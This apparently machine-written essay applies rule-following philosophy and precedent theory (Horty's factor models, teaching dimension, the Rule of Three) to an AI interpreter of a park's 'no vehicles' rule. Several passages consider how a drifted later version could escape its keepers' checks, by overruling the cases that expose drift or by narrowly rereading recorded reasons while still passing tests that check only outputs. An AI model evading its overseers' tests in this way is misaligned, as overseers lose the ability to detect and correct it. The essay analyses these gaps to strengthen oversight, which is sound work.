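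In Robert Brandom's account of judging, even the highest court is answerable to other judges. Taking the idea from Hegel, he considers an idealised common-law judge who has no statute and must decide from earlier decisions alone. She picks out some of them as important, presents them as gradually revealing a principle, and applies that principle to the case before her. Her ruling applies an inherited norm and also shapes it, because later judges inherit her decision along with the others. They may follow it, confine it to its facts or treat it as a mistake, so she answers to them as well as to her predecessors. No judge settles the norm permanently, since a judge who overrules her must in turn answer to later ones.

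On this account, the four park rulings never contained a complete rule about wheelchairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related proposal by George Wilson, who reads Kripke as showing that what we mean by an expression is settled only over time. Critics reply that the proposal may collapse into subjectivism, or that it is open to the same sceptical attack as the other proposals. Brandom's judges face a similar worry. A long line of them might move from barring buses to admitting them by steps that each seemed reasonable, and if nothing beyond their judgments determines the rule, it is hard to say that they went wrong.

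In Brandom's account, judges have authority over their successors but also answer to them, because successors can reject their rulings. Closing the canon removes this check, since the first interpreter's rulings bind every later version of the system and no later version may reject them. The canon's keepers could restore the balance by letting later versions overrule old cases, but then a version that had drifted could overrule the cases that would expose the drift.

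### The disputed cases

Wittgenstein took his examples from activities in which people rarely disagree. In section 240 he notes that disputes do not break out among mathematicians over whether somebody has obeyed a rule. He counts this agreement as part of the framework in which language works. Arulanantham stresses that nobody arranges this agreement. Pupils in different schools give the same answers without consulting each other, whereas judges on a panel may agree only because they conferred.

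Simon Blackburn, whom Arulanantham quotes, argues that if going wrong means departing from what everyone else does, nobody can go wrong where people have no common practice. Judges and scholars regularly disagree about cases, and legal systems have courts of appeal because they expect this. So the community seems to supply no standard in exactly the cases for which people want a judge.

The legal philosopher Brian Bix saw hard cases as the main difficulty for this view, and said that Wittgenstein explains easy cases but has little to offer on hard ones. Arulanantham thinks the comparison between law and mathematics depends on which examples we choose. Law looks full of dispute if we compare the constitutional right to privacy with adding, but not if we compare the speed limit with Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

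His own objection would stand even if lawyers agreed as often as mathematicians do. Wittgenstein holds that what counts as correct depends on the activity, and that we must look at each activity to find out. In arithmetic, reasons soon run out, and a teacher whose pupil keeps asking why can only say "This is simply what I do", which nobody minds because nobody needed a reason. But a court uses the force of the state against the person who loses, and she is entitled to ask why. If the answer is that judges happen to go on this way, the decision will seem arbitrary to her, especially if she doesn't belong to the "we" whose habits decided it.

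Arulanantham requires three things of any theory of correct judging. It must fit the particular features of law, it must not explain decisions by adding further rules that themselves need applying, and whatever determines the decisions must be able to justify them. He thinks Fiss's interpretive community could meet the first two requirements but not the third. A shared professional culture may well explain how judges get from a rule to a result, but the public did not choose that culture, and he sees no reason to think people would choose it under ideal conditions.

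The usual answer to the point about disagreement is that courts see an unrepresentative sample of legal questions, because people who expect the same result have little reason to pay lawyers to argue about it. Suppose that 10,000 people a year arrive at the park gate with something on wheels, and that 10 of them dispute the gatekeeper's decision. A court that heard all 10 would find disagreement in every case, though 99.9 per cent of the arrivals caused none. Arulanantham accepts that parties settle many disputes because they can tell how a court would decide, but replies that this doesn't show that the legal rule determines the decision. Somebody who knows that a court is very conservative may correctly predict its decision in a gay rights case without knowing any of the law.

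The answer seems right but incomplete. The practice of applying signs like the one at the park is about as settled as the practice of counting apples, and by that standard an interpreter that lets in a bus on an ordinary run is wrong. But the practice doesn't settle the 10 disputed arrivals. It also doesn't meet Arulanantham's demand for reasons, which applies to an AI interpreter at least as strongly as to a judge, because the people at the gate have even less reason to think of the AI's habits as their own.

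### A record that corrects nobody

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's solution to the testing of language models. Other people continue to correct a human speaker's use of words, while a model under test faces only a benchmark, which they call "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". A canon of rulings is also such a record. When a gatekeeper lets a car through, a passer-by may object, and the gatekeeper may change what he does. A canon may include a past objection to a bus, but it provides no correction when an interpreter meets a case that is not on the list.

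The keepers could try to make up for this during training. Children learn to use words as adults do because they spend years among them, hear words used in many situations and want to be understood. Engineers can partly imitate this by training a system on many uses of "vehicle", with corrections, instead of four rulings. This may well give the system the technique that Baker and Hacker have in mind. But it does not ensure that the system's use of the word continues to match the community's after training, and people rely on one another's corrections throughout their lives.

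A standing panel of citizens could supply the missing corrections. Each year the panel would decide new cases without seeing the system's answers, and the keepers would compare the two sets of answers. The panel would be a real community with an ongoing practice, but its rulings would change as the town's habits changed, and the authors closed the canon to keep the reading of their text from changing. Barman and colleagues add that a practice determines which answers count as correct but does not show what capacity in a speaker produces them. Arvan's worry about systems that match the intended rule only for a time would therefore remain.

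### Copies that check one another

An institution that expects to outlast its human members might let AI systems correct the interpreter, for example by running a thousand copies of it and having each check the others' rulings. This resembles Wittgenstein's example, in section 265 of the *Investigations*, of someone who buys several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Exact copies of the interpreter share its faults, so they would pass Kripke's test by agreeing with one another, and the test would not detect those faults.

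If nine interpreters each decide 80 per cent of cases correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98 per cent of the time. Nine identical copies are right only 80 per cent of the time, because they all make the same errors. This calculation assumes a right answer apart from the vote, which Kripke does not provide. But even on his account, a community is useful because its members can diverge and others can notice, and exact copies never diverge.

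Copies with different histories can disagree, and so can separately trained systems, although experiments would have to show how often. It is less clear whether one system's objection to another would amount to a correction. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that it would not. He relies on Brandom's idea that speakers keep score of what each is committed to and entitled to claim. On his account, a language model's output counts in this scorekeeping only when a person takes it up and assesses it. He regards any conventions that language models settle on among themselves as stable patterns that are not norms until people endorse them. An exchange that no person reads or acts on is, in his terms, signal processing.

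For Fenoglio, taking part in a practice means holding a position in which others can challenge you and make you bear the consequences of being wrong. This doesn't depend on ability. Seo and Thorson mention that human groups impose such consequences by striking off doctors or disbarring lawyers. Nobody has worked out what would count as disbarring one copy of an AI system, since an identical copy could replace it the same day. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give AI systems such a position, and denies only that a system would acquire it just by becoming more capable.

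*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) argues that signals developed by artificial agents meet Wittgenstein's criteria for a language game. The agents started with no language and developed the signals through reinforcement learning, in which they were rewarded for success at a task. The signals are said to qualify because the agents use them regularly, there are public criteria for correct use, and the signals are part of a coordinated activity. The reward provides the practice that makes a use correct or incorrect. The paper leaves it to the reader's philosophical commitments whether the agents follow a rule or merely behave in accord with one.

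Reward does seem to serve part of the purpose that corrections serve among people, but its effect depends on what is rewarded. In a shared task, a misleading signal makes the task fail, but an interpreter that admits a wheelchair has not failed until somebody decides what counts as success. If engineers reward the copies for agreeing with one another, the copies may settle on admitting wheelchairs or on barring them, and either practice would be stable. If engineers reward them for agreeing with people, then people are still the community that corrects. The copies might therefore share a practice of using the word "vehicle", and even correct each other within it, without its being the practice in which the authors wrote. The community view does not give the copies authority over the authors' text merely because there are a thousand of them.

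### A public that learns from its interpreter

The people who use the park could remain the community, and at first their agreement would be good evidence. If the interpreter turned away prams, parents would complain and the keepers would know that something was wrong. After fifty years, though, the same people may have learned from the interpreter what a vehicle is. Children would have grown up seeing what it let in and what it kept out, and the town's lawyers would have based their advice on its rulings. The public would then agree with nearly every ruling, but largely because they had learned from the earlier ones.

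Wittgenstein considered an extreme case of this in section 258, where he imagines a man who invents a sign for a private sensation and writes it in his diary whenever the sensation seems to return. The man's only test of whether he uses the sign correctly is whether it seems correct to him, and Wittgenstein says that we can't talk about "right" here at all. A town whose only guide to the word "vehicle" was an interpreter that had itself learned the word from the town would be in something like the diarist's position, even with thousands of people.

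Human courts also influence the language they interpret, and nobody thinks this abolishes the difference between a good ruling and a bad one. Brandom would regard this influence as the ordinary way norms develop. The important question is whether the public could still reject a ruling. People learn "vehicle" from road signs, insurance forms and conversation as well as from park gates, and judges retire and are replaced by others who learned the word elsewhere. A permanent interpreter that decided every such question at every gate would remove most of these independent sources. The keepers could protect some of them by asking people about each new kind of case, and recording their answers, before the interpreter rules on it. They could also compare towns that use the interpreter with towns that don't, while some towns still do without it.

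### The wheelchair at the gate

In many places today, the community view gives a clear answer about the wheelchair. People in powered wheelchairs go into parks past signs that forbid vehicles, and passers-by would tell a gatekeeper who stopped one that he had misunderstood the sign. The same practice keeps out private cars with drivers, though the canon's five features do not distinguish them from powered wheelchairs. On this view, an interpreter that barred the wheelchair would be wrong.

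A community may have no practice that settles a case, as when the first powered wheelchair reaches the gate before anybody has a habit of admitting or refusing such things. In his 1939 Cambridge lectures, Wittgenstein imagined training a pupil to continue a series below 100 and not minding what the pupil did after that. The pupil could not make a mistake past 100, because nobody had a practice of treating anything there as one. If the town likewise has no practice for deciding whether a powered wheelchair is a "vehicle", the sign neither bars the wheelchair nor admits it, and the interpreter's ruling will help to start the practice that later rulings must fit. If the interpreter refuses the wheelchair and enough people side with its user in protest, the community will have made the refusal a mistake. If they accept the refusal and their children grow up seeing wheelchairs turned away, barring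 them will become what the town calls following the rule.

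## The view that precedents constrain without a general rule

The last three views each look for one rule behind the canon, identified by its simplicity, by what the authors had in mind or by the habits of a town. Yet common-law judges, who decide largely from earlier decisions, apply old cases without agreeing on the rule that any of them stands for. Some legal theorists conclude that the search for the rule is a mistake. They think a decided case binds later judges by comparison. A judge must follow it if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won the old one, and she need not say which general rule the old case followed.

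### The search for the ratio

The *ratio decidendi* (Latin for "reason for deciding") of a precedent, or ratio for short, is the part of the judgment that binds later courts. Lawyers long hoped for a reliable way to extract it from each case.

The legal realist Herman Oliphant explained in 1928 why it is hard to derive a rule from a single case. In his example, a father persuades his daughter not to marry a man she has promised to marry, and a court holds that the father owes the man nothing. The case may show that fathers are free to do this to daughters, that parents are free to do it to any of their children, or that anyone may induce anyone to break any promise. Each proposition is wider than the one before, and the decision follows from all of them. Oliphant advised studying how courts respond to the facts before them and paying less attention to what they say.

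Two years later Arthur Goodhart, an American who taught law in England, proposed that the ratio consists of the facts the judge treated as material, together with the outcome. The judge's reasoning need not be good, since courts sometimes reach a sound decision for a bad reason. Goodhart also presumed that facts of person, time and place are immaterial unless the judge indicates otherwise, which excludes rules that protect only people named MacPherson.

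Julius Stone tested this method in 1959 on *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a famous British negligence case. May Donoghue drank ginger beer that a friend had bought for her in a Scottish café. She said that the opaque bottle contained a decomposed snail and that she suffered "shock and severe gastro enteritis", as Lord Buckmaster recorded. She had no contract with anyone, so she sued the manufacturer. Her claim, in Buckmaster's summary, was that whoever makes an article for consumption and sells it in a container that prevents inspection owes the consumer a duty to keep harmful things out of it. In 1932 the House of Lords allowed her appeal by three votes to two, with Buckmaster dissenting.

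Stone asked what the material facts were. The harmful thing could be described as a dead snail, a snail, a noxious foreign body, a noxious foreign element or a noxious element of any kind. The victim could be described as a Scottish widow, a Scotswoman, a woman, an adult, a human being or a legal person. Pairing one description from each list gives 30 rules, and Stone made similar lists for the bottle, the manufacturer, the injury and other facts. A lawyer using Goodhart's method learns which facts to use but not how generally to describe them.

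A little more than three years after *Donoghue*, the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Australia, stated the ratio of the case, according to a paper published by the Supreme Court of Western Australia. The claimant had caught dermatitis from woollen underpants that contained a chemical left over from manufacture. Lord Wright, who wrote the Privy Council's opinion, had told one of the *Donoghue* majority judges in 1932 that he was glad "this fundamental rule of law" would at last be established, but he still had to decide whether it extended from sealed drinks to underwear. He found for the claimant, holding that the seal on the bottle had not been essential. A court that took the seal to be material could have refused the claim without disputing any fact or outcome in *Donoghue*.

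### Comparing cases factor by factor

Computer scientists who wrote programs to argue from precedents avoided the problem by never extracting a rule. HYPO, which Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed in the 1980s, represented a trade secrets lawsuit by its *factors*, legally relevant facts that each favour one side. CATO, a later program for teaching law students, arranged the factors in a hierarchy. The philosopher John Horty turned this way of arguing into a theory of how precedents constrain. In *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, Mullins (2026) defines the theory's two versions exactly and links the simpler one, the *result model*, to Goodhart, because that model uses only the facts and the outcome.

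Suppose a court decided an old case X for side s against side t. Write Xˢ for the factors in X that favour s, and Xᵗ for those that favour t. A new case Y is at least as strong for s as X was if

Xˢ ⊆ Yˢ and Yᵗ ⊆ Xᵗ,

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. So the new case has at least the winner's factors and at most the loser's. If both conditions hold, the court must decide Y for s. This is the a fortiori constraint, after the Latin for "with stronger reason".

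A judge can make the comparison without saying how much a factor matters or why, because nothing about the new case makes it worse for the old winner. If each case has a factor favouring s that the other lacks, the constraint does not apply and the judge may decide either way.

### Eleven settled types

To apply this to the park, somebody has to say which side each recorded feature favours. If a motor and wheels favour barring, and an emergency call, a person carried and city ownership favour admission, then the four rulings also constrain decisions about types they did not cover.

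| Ruling | Factors for barring | Factors for admission | Outcome | Types settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: city bus | motor, wheels | person, city | barred | 4 |
| B: tracked machine | motor | none | barred | 2 |
| C: hire bicycle | wheels | person, city | admitted | 4 |
| D: ambulance on call | motor, wheels | emergency, person, city | admitted | 4 |

Ruling A bars every type that has a motor and wheels and is not on an emergency call, regardless of who owns it or whether it carries anyone. Rulings A and B both cover an empty private car, and C and D share two types, so the four rulings together bar 5 types and admit 6. That settles 11 of the 32 types and leaves 21 open.

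The private powered wheelchair is among the barred types. Like the bus, it has a motor and wheels and carries a person, but it lacks the city ownership that counted in the bus's favour, and the bus was barred even with that. The private car with its driver is of the same type, so it is barred for the same reason.

Some of the open types are surprising. Ruling D does not require admitting a private ambulance on call with a patient, because city ownership might have helped the ambulance in that ruling get in. Ruling C does not require admitting somebody riding her own bicycle. A picnic basket left on the grass has none of the five features, and no ruling covers it. In these cases the interpreter must use its own judgement, and the canon neither supports nor condemns the result. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) restates Horty's theory using classifiers,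 functions that sort cases by outcome. Its notation has a question mark as a third value beside the two decisions.

An interpreter must still keep its new rulings consistent with the old ones and with each other. Suppose it admitted the wheelchair without recording any new factor. The bus had the wheelchair's only factor for admission and one more, so it would have to be admitted too, although ruling A barred it. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example from trade secrets law. One court decides for the plaintiff, and another decides for the defendant although the second plaintiff had more factors for him and fewer against him. The two precedents can then require opposite outcomes in a third case. The paper resolves such conflicts by the dates of the decisions and the rank of the courts. The keepers of a closed canon would have to give the older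 ruling priority, since a successor could otherwise escape any ruling by contradicting it.

An interpreter that decided all 32 types without breaking the a fortiori constraint would be following one of exactly 2,356 rules that fit the canon, compared with 268,435,456 without the constraint. All 2,356 bar the wheelchair, but for each open type, some allow it and others bar it. On the comparison view, the keepers do not need to find the right rule among them, because the canon does not contain one.

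The keepers are also more likely to notice if a later version has changed. They can test it on 11 types whose outcomes they know, so their chance of noticing a change on one type picked at random rises from 4 in 32 to 11 in 32. They can also check whether its answers on the other 21 types conflict with each other, without knowing any of those answers in advance. A system that filled in the open types by tossing a coin would avoid every conflict only about once in 890 attempts. But a system that had drifted from one consistent rule to another would pass both checks if the two rules agreed on the 11 settled types.

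### Who chose the factors?

These results depend on a list of five features and an opinion about which side each one favours. The canon supports only two of these opinions. The bus and the bicycle differ only in the motor and had different outcomes, so the motor must favour barring if it favours anything. The bus and the ambulance likewise show that an emergency favours admission. No two rulings differ only in wheels, only in passengers or only in ownership. Each of these three features could favour either side without making the four rulings inconsistent, so there are eight ways to complete the list. The wheelchair is barred under five of them and left open under three.

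The next table changes one decision at a time from the list used above.

| Change to the factors | Types settled | Wheelchair |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11 of 32 | barred |
| city ownership favours barring | 17 of 32 | open |
| ownership does not count | 9 of 16 | barred |
| "mobility aid" added, favouring admission | 17 of 64 | open |

If the drafters wanted to stop the city's fleet from taking short cuts across the grass, city ownership counts against the bus. The private wheelchair lacks that factor, so ruling A no longer binds it. Counting city ownership this way settles more types than before but reopens the disputed one, the wheelchair. So the fact that a list of factors settles more types is no evidence that the list is correct.

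Most people would probably add "mobility aid" to the list of factors. The wheelchair then has a factor that the bus lacked, so an interpreter may admit it, while the private car remains barred. When the same term was added to the vocabulary of a simplicity test, the shortest rule still barred the wheelchair, because no ruling had yet required a longer one. Here the interpreter can distinguish the wheelchair from the bus without a further ruling, but it may also choose to bar the wheelchair.

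Each new factor also raises the question of whether the old cases had it. The keepers can safely assume that the bus was not a mobility aid, but if the new factor were "noisy", the record might not show whether the tracked machine had it. Mullins discusses the same difficulty with an animal that may or may not have been on a leash. Treating a fact as absent because the record doesn't mention it requires what logicians call the closed-world assumption, which he argues holds for some factors and not for others. The absence of a fact may also favour neither side. In a trade secrets case, it helps the plaintiff if the defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee, but the lack of a bribe does not help the defendant.

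The theory also assumes that a factor always favours the same side. Wheels seem to favour barring something because vehicles usually have them. But among heavy machines, tracks may tear up the grass more than tyres do, so wheels could be a reason to admit one. Keepers who believed this would need a separate factor for each combination of motor and wheels. They could keep splitting factors until every type had its own, and then each ruling would bind only the type it concerned.

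So the underdetermination has moved from the choice of a rule to the choice of factors. Stone's lists of descriptions also apply here, since someone must decide whether the relevant factor in the bottle was a snail or a noxious element. This is a weakness if the view is meant to settle the wheelchair case from the canon alone, but less of one if the keepers can write down the factors while the authors are alive. Asking people which of five features count in favour of entry is much easier than asking them to decide 32 cases.

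### Whether anything binds without a rule

The legal philosopher Grant Lamond argues that precedents do not lay down rules. In his view, a decision records the court's judgement that, on the facts before it, certain reasons defeated the reasons on the other side. Later courts must treat that judgement as correct for those facts, but they may reach a different result when the new facts include a reason that the first court did not have to weigh.

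Lamond's account fits how the first interpreter dealt with the ambulance. Suppose it had barred the bus first. On Lamond's account, it judged that the bus's motor outweighed its passengers and its ownership by the city. It had not weighed an emergency, so it could later admit the ambulance without changing that ruling. If the ruling had laid down the rule "bar whatever is motorised", the interpreter would have had to turn the ambulance away or change the rule. Judges also describe themselves as distinguishing earlier cases, and rarely as amending the law when they do so.

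Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin hold the opposite view in *Demystifying Legal Reasoning* (2008). They think that a precedent can bind only if it lays down a rule, and that a judge without one is deciding what seems best. On this theory, a judge who distinguishes a precedent is modifying its rule or covertly overruling it. Part of their argument concerns a later judge who thinks a precedent was wrong. If she believes that the bus should have been let in, her own weighing of the reasons also lets in the wheelchair. She can't use that weighing to work out how strong a case for barring must be, because by that weighing even the case for barring the bus was too weak.

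The result model can meet this complaint, because a judge can see without weighing anything that the wheelchair lacks one of the bus's advantages. Alexander and Sherwin's other complaint is harder to meet. Any two cases differ in countless ways, and nothing in the old case shows which differences matter. Even the statement that a motor never counts in favour of entry is general, since it covers every vehicle. Alexander and Sherwin are right that comparison requires some generalisations, but these fall well short of a rule that assigns an outcome to every case. The park factors are compatible with 2,356 such rules and still determine the decision for 11 types, so a body of cases can constrain an interpreter without singling out one rule.

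That answer holds only while the list of factors stays fixed. An interpreter that may add factors freely can escape any precedent, because the new case will always have some feature that the old one lacked. An interpreter that may never add one must keep barring the wheelchair if the list lacks "mobility aid". Lamond would say that a new factor must be a genuine reason, so the colour of the wheelchair would not count. Human judges are fairly good at recognising spurious distinctions, and other lawyers criticise them when they fail. The keepers could let an AI interpreter propose a new factor but require people to approve it before it affects any ruling. Those people would not need to decide the case, only whether the proposed fact is relevant and which side it favours.

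Schauer, in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, clarifies what the keepers would gain or give up. He uses "rule" more narrowly than it was used for the park's columns of outcomes, to mean a generalisation that people follow even where it fails to serve its purpose. A restaurant that treats "No dogs allowed" as such a rule turns away a well-behaved guide dog. A decision-maker whom Schauer calls *particularistic* lets the guide dog in, because she treats the generalisation as only a rule of thumb. A third kind of decision-maker, between these two, counts the value of having a rule as one consideration among others in each case. Schauer argues that law can take any of these forms. Courts that decide each case on its merits, under rules that settle only who decides and by what procedure, could still make up a legal system.

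He thus supports those who deny that a canon must contain a rule to count as law. But he also treats rules as ways of allocating power, which counts against the comparison view as a safeguard. When a legislature sets the driving age at sixteen, police officers no longer decide who is mature enough to drive. The keepers closed their canon because they did not want to rely on the judgement of every later version, but comparison leaves the 21 open types to that judgement.

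### Adding the reasons

Horty's other version, the *reason model*, narrows this discretion by recording why the court decided as it did. The reason must be a set of factors present in the case that favoured the winner. By deciding for that reason, the court ranks it above every set of factors in the case that favoured the loser, and later courts must not reverse that ranking.

Mullins illustrates the model with an airline that refuses to carry a passenger's pet crocodile. The animal is leashed or caged, which favours the passenger, but it is a risk to safety or hygiene, which favours the airline. The court finds no discrimination because of the risk, and so ranks the risk above the leash. Another passenger brings a dog that is also leashed and a risk, but it is her assistance animal. The court may not rely on the leash to find for her, but it may rely on her need for the dog, since the court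 in the crocodile case never compared that reason with the risk. She could also win under the result model, but under that model the reason the court gave would not matter.

Suppose the first park interpreter recorded that it barred the bus because of the motor and admitted the ambulance because of the emergency. In doing so, it ranked a motor above passengers and city ownership together, and an emergency above a motor and wheels together. Later interpreters must admit the 16 types that are on an emergency call and bar the 8 others that have a motor. The two reasons settle 24 of the 32 types, including the private ambulance. The first interpreter did not have to rule out other considerations, so a later one could still distinguish a mobility aid in the way the court distinguished the dog.

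Courts sometimes avoid a precedent's recorded reason by reinterpreting it more narrowly. A later interpreter might claim that the bus was excluded because it was motorised *and wheeled*. The original reason barred a tracked city machine with a driver, but the new one would leave that case open. Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. The House of Lords used it to narrow an old doctrine that employers were not liable when one employee injured another, by confining the earlier cases to employees engaged in the same activity. The legal realist Karl Llewellyn described the extreme form, in which a court confines a case "to its particular facts".

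Mullins proves that if courts may reread reasons without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model. The recorded reasons then have no force of their own. Comparison alone settles 9 of the 24 park types that the two reasons cover, and the other 15 would be open to any interpreter willing to reread those reasons. He also points out that restrictive reinterpretation never changes the outcome of an old case. A new version could therefore reread every reason in the canon this way and still pass a test that checks only whether it reproduces the old rulings.

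Horty does not count this practice as distinguishing, because he thinks it implicitly overrules the precedent. Mullins treats it as a limited kind of overruling that needs a stronger justification than distinguishing, and he defends the reason model by proposing further limits on it. Keepers who store the reasons with the rulings can adopt a strict limit that forbids later versions from adding anything to those reasons. To enforce it, they would test with new cases that the original reason covers but the narrower one does not, such as the tracked city machine.

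### How far real precedents reach

The park has five features, but a real field of law has many more. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) considers a scheme of 26 factors, which allows 2^26, or 67,108,864, descriptions of a case. With so many factors, a lawyer can nearly always find one that distinguishes her case from an unwelcome precedent. Recording reasons helps but, according to the paper, falls far short of solving the problem.

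Suppose 13 factors favour each side, and a precedent had three factors for the winner and two for the loser. The precedent settles any new case that has the winner's three factors, any combination of the other ten on that side, and no factors for the loser beyond the original two. That gives 2^10 × 2^2 = 4,096 descriptions, about one in 16,000 of those possible. Even 180 precedents of this size, with no overlap, would settle only about 1 per cent. Real lawsuits cluster in a small part of the possible descriptions, so precedents may settle a much larger share of actual disputes.

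*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* recommends splitting each case into issues and comparing precedents issue by issue. In trade secrets law, one issue is whether the owner took measures to keep the information from outsiders, and only two factors bear on it, so four rulings cover every possibility. No issue depends directly on more than five factors or sub-issues, so none needs more than 32 cases to resolve it fully. The paper expresses hope that lawyers could collect enough cases, since one existing program already used more than 180. Van Woerkom and colleagues (2023) similarly extend Horty's theory with a factor hierarchy like CATO's, which lets a court reason from precedents in several steps.

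The park keepers could do the same by first deciding whether a thing is dangerous, based on its motor and wheels, and then whether it has a good reason to enter, based on emergency, passenger and owner. The final ruling would depend only on those two answers. Four rulings would settle the first issue for every combination of factors, eight the second and four the last, so 16 rulings would replace 32. Fewer rulings are needed because of a decision to judge danger by motor and wheels alone. The keepers would have to get that decision from the authors, because the four original rulings are consistent with rules that violate it.

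## When a finite list of cases does determine a rule

If the park's keepers judged danger by motor and wheels alone, they would need 16 rulings instead of 32, because that decision excludes many rules before anyone rules on a case. The *candidate class* is the set of rules that an interpreter or tester is willing to consider. Kripke's sceptic accepts no limit on this class. He first disagrees with the other views here, since each of them excludes some rules or at least ranks them last. Once someone has limited the class, a short list of cases can leave exactly one rule.

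### From 243 rules to one

Suppose the people who wrote the park's ban tell the keepers that it bars a thing if and only if the thing meets a single set of conditions, with certain features present and certain others absent. Each of the five recorded features must then be present, must be absent or does not matter, so the class of possible rules contains 3^5 = 243 rules. One of them is "bar whatever is motorised and not on an emergency call". Another ignores all five features and bars everything.

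| Ruling | What it shows | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 243 |
| A: city bus barred | no condition can be one that the bus fails | 32 |
| B: tracked machine barred | wheels, passengers and ownership do not matter | 4 |
| C: hire bicycle admitted | a motor is necessary | 2 |
| D: ambulance on call admitted | the absence of an emergency is necessary | 1 |

After ruling A, a rule can either require the bus's value for a feature or ignore that feature. With five features, that leaves 2^5 = 32 rules. The interpreter also barred the tracked machine, which differs from the bus in wheels, passengers and ownership, so the rule can only include conditions on the motor and the emergency. The bicycle ruling then eliminates the two rules that do not require a motor, and the ambulance ruling eliminates "bar whatever is motorised".

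The surviving rule bars anything motorised that is not on an emergency call. It decides all 32 types, including the wheelchair, which it bars. Choosing the shortest description picked out the same rule, but no preference for short rules is needed here, because each of the other 242 rules in the class contradicts a ruling. The rival rule, which exempts private, occupied machines, still fits the canon. It is outside the class because it needs an "or" to say that a barred machine must be city-owned or carrying nobody.

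### Teaching dimension

In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) studied how many examples a helpful teacher needs to teach a rule. They call a list of decided cases a teaching sequence for a rule if no other rule in the class fits it. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the rule in it that is hardest to teach.

For rules like the 243, with n features of which r matter, they prove that the shortest teaching sequence has r + 2 or n + 1 cases, whichever is smaller. Two of the five features matter in the park, so the minimum is four. The park canon also follows their method. It begins with two barred cases that agree on the features that matter and differ on all the others. Then, for each feature that matters, it adds an admitted case that differs from the bus only in that feature. A rule that depended on all five features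 would take six rulings to teach, which is the teaching dimension of the whole class.

The teacher must know the rule and choose the cases, but need not know how the learner works. Every learner that considers only rules in the class and never contradicts a ruling must be able to learn the rule from the list. Goldman and Kearns added this requirement to prevent collusion. Without it, the keepers and the interpreter could agree on a codebook. There are 992 ordered pairs of different types, so they could assign a different pair to each of the 243 rules and ignore the outcomes of the cases. A successor who had lost the codebook could not decode the pair, whereas any careful reader who knows the class can work out the rule from rulings A to D.

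Poorly chosen cases eliminate fewer rules. If the keepers had recorded a private car with its driver instead of the tracked machine, four rules would still have fit the list, because no case would have shown that wheels and passengers do not matter.

The size of the class is a poor guide to the number of rulings needed. Suppose the class contains only 33 rules for the park, one that bars all 32 types and 32 that each admit a different type. Each "barred" ruling eliminates only one rival to the rule without exceptions, so a teacher needs all 32 rulings to show that there is no exception. A reader who suspects that a text contains one hidden exception is in the same position. If the rule without exceptions were not a candidate, a single ruling that admits a type would identify the rule.

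Rules with alternative clauses cause a related difficulty. Goldman and Kearns point out that a teacher's examples can force a learner to add a clause but cannot show that there are no more, so the learner has to be told how many to expect. If the park rule may have two clauses, the rule with the exception for private, occupied machines becomes possible again. Both of its clauses cover motorised machines that are not on call. One bars those owned by the city, and the other bars those carrying nobody. The cases then no longer settle whether the wheelchair is barred.

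*On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) shows that for one class of fairly short formulas, the number of examples needed to teach the hardest rule grows exponentially. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) describes an infinite class in which no rule has a finite teaching sequence.

An AI system may also not be the kind of learner the theory assumes. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) notes that the classic definition applies to a learner that keeps every rule consistent with the examples, while modern systems settle on one rule by minimising a measure of error plus a penalty. Nothing would limit a neural network trained on the four rulings to the 243 rules. The keepers could require it to state its rule in the permitted form and have a simple program apply that rule. Whoever records whether a thing is "motorised" would then make most of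 the judgements.

### If the intended rule is outside the class

The calculation assumes that the authors' rule is one of the 243. If they would have exempted mobility aids, a feature that nobody recorded, the four rulings would still lead to one rule, but it would be the wrong one.

Adding "mobility aid" as a sixth feature increases the class to 3^6 = 729 rules. Only two of these fit the canon, one that ignores mobility aids and one that exempts them, and a single ruling on the wheelchair would decide between them. With six features and no limit on the class, 2^60 rules fit the canon, and the same ruling would only halve that number.

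Rulings can also show that a class of rules is wrong. If the first interpreter had admitted the wheelchair while the keepers recorded only five features, none of the 243 rules would have fitted, and the keepers would have known that they had left something out. They therefore have a reason to record more rulings than they need to teach the rule. Once only one rule is left, it predicts the outcome for each of the 28 other types, so every further ruling tests the class. If the interpreter decided those types by tossing a coin, the chance that ten new rulings would all match the predictions would be 1 in 1,024.

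### Three hundred unseen cases

The keepers may care less about the exact rule than about how often a new version gets a case wrong. Statisticians can put an upper limit on that error rate without first specifying a class of candidate rules. Suppose the keepers draw 300 cases at random from those to come, have a saved copy of the first interpreter decide them, and give only the facts to a new version that has never seen them. If the new version would get 1 per cent or more of such cases wrong, its chance of answering all 300 correctly is at most 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. If it does answer them all correctly, statisticians say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 1 per cent. The 95 per cent describes how reliably the test catches versions with an error rate of 1 per cent or more.

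For n cases without an error, the limit is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which is close to 3/n when n is large. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call this the Rule of Three and trace it to papers of 1981 and 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications, since an accident that has not happened in 300 operations may still happen in the next. Evaluators of AI systems now use the same arithmetic. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives 299 as the exact number of clean trials needed for a 1 per cent limit.

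The formula requires that the cases are independent random draws, that they come from the population the claim is about, and that the system has not seen them. The second condition is easy to forget. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports 604 test cases without a final failure and derives a failure rate below about 0.5 per cent, but only for cases drawn from the mixture it evaluated.

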